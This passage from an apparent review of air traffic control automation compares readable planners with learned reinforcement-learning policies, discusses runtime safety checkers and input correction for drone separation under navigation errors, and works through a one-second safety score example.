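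Research outside aviation helps explain when a readable policy can perform as well as a large network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large networks. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the originals. A readable policy could also win the video game Pong, where 20 numbers describe the situation, but none could master Seaquest, which has 180. The researchers measured readability by size and running time, without asking any people.

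A sector with 20 aircraft, each described by six numbers, has 120 numbers in total, which is closer to Seaquest. Mallard avoids this problem by using only two aircraft at a time to pick a strategy and leaving the rest of the traffic to the simulation. This supports the claim that a readable planner can compete where there are few options, and explains why dense clusters are a problem.

Whether a readable policy counts as solving a task also depends on the pass mark. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a decision tree that imitated a network scored 488 out of 500 at balancing a pole, and the network scored 500. At making a simulated robot run, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. Kohler and colleagues count any score above 3,000 on that task as solved, so the tree passes even though its score is more than 40 per cent lower than the network's.

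Supporters of readable planners also argue that explanations added afterwards are no substitute. The trees that imitated TAPAS's flow planner sometimes gave different answers from the network, and someone reading a tree could not tell when. Mallard's record avoids this problem because it comes from the search itself. It shows that a descent ranks above a climb, but not why the experts ranked them that way.

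The opposing argument is that controllers may benefit more from good advice with an imperfect explanation than from worse advice with a perfect one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* leaves open whether an agent should count as safe if it consistently performs well but its developers cannot fully explain its choices. It also notes that the UK has no established way to certify a reinforcement-learning agent for air traffic control.

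### A learned policy with a readable checker

One compromise is to let a learned policy propose a clearance and have a conventional program check it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes shields, which reject or replace an unsafe command, from safety filters, which change it as little as possible, and runtime assurance, which switches to a trusted backup. The paper stresses that an alarm is not enough. If the checker rejects a turn for A with 90 seconds left, the controller needs another solution, such as Mallard's fallback to free levels.

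This design appeals to regulators because the safety argument depends on the checker, so developers can retrain the policy without starting the approval again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such checkers does not allow this. A checker could come to depend on the policy if, for example, it approved A's turn on the assumption that the policy would later turn A back. A new version of the policy might not do so, which would invalidate the approval. A test that assumes no further instructions, like Mallard's, avoids this problem.

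The policy and the checker can also share an error. If both have the wrong level for C, the policy may propose a descent for B and the checker will approve it. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that safety layers use partly independent evidence.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a checker on delivery drones. A learned policy chose each second whether a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed, while errors in satellite navigation made other drones seem further away than they were. The checker gave each situation a score:

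*h* = |*r*|² − 100² + α(*r*·*v*)

Here *r* and *v* are the relative position in metres and the relative velocity in metres per second, 100 metres is the required separation, and α sets the weight given to the closing speed. The checker allowed an action only if the score would keep at least 80 per cent of its value over the next second.

Suppose two drones are 300 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, and α is 5. The score is 50,000. If the drone holds its speed, the score falls to 40,400, which is just acceptable. If it speeds up by one step, the score falls to about 35,700, and the checker blocks the action. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it covers only one second and is little help in predicting how the encounter will end.

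In simulated traffic of about 65 drones, this checker did not measurably improve safety. Zongo and Wei then corrected the policy's inputs instead of its actions, shifting the other drones' positions in those inputs towards where they might be in the worst case. Passes within 100 metres fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. When the navigation data were accurate, however, the correction raised them from 0.02 to 0.08.

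Here, traceability competes with performance. Only the checker on actions offers a guarantee that a regulator could examine, while correcting the inputs leaves safety to the policy. But the checker was weak, because it checked only one second ahead and overrode a policy that had learned to plan several steps. A checker that simulated the next 15 minutes might do much better.

Even a perfect checker answers only some of the controller's questions. Suppose the policy proposes turning A right 15 degrees, and the developers have the checker test other options as well:

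| Option | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A turns right 15° | Safe, passes B at 7.4 NM |
| A turns left 15° | Safe, passes B at 7.4 NM |
| A turns right 20° | Safe, passes B at 9.8 NM |
| B descends 1,000 feet | Unsafe, conflicts with C |

The controller can now see why the proposed turn is safe, what else would work and which aircraft rules out the descent. The check does not show why the policy selected the right turn, because it approves three options equally. The display could show how much distance each option adds, but that may not be why the policy selected the turn. Splitting the policy's values into safety and efficiency, as Wang and colleagues did, would come closer to showing the actual reason.

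Learning can also play a smaller role. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* used it to improve the rules of a geometric method rather than replace them, much as MAHALO's agent adjusted the distance to aim for. With this approach, only the choice of setting remains opaque.
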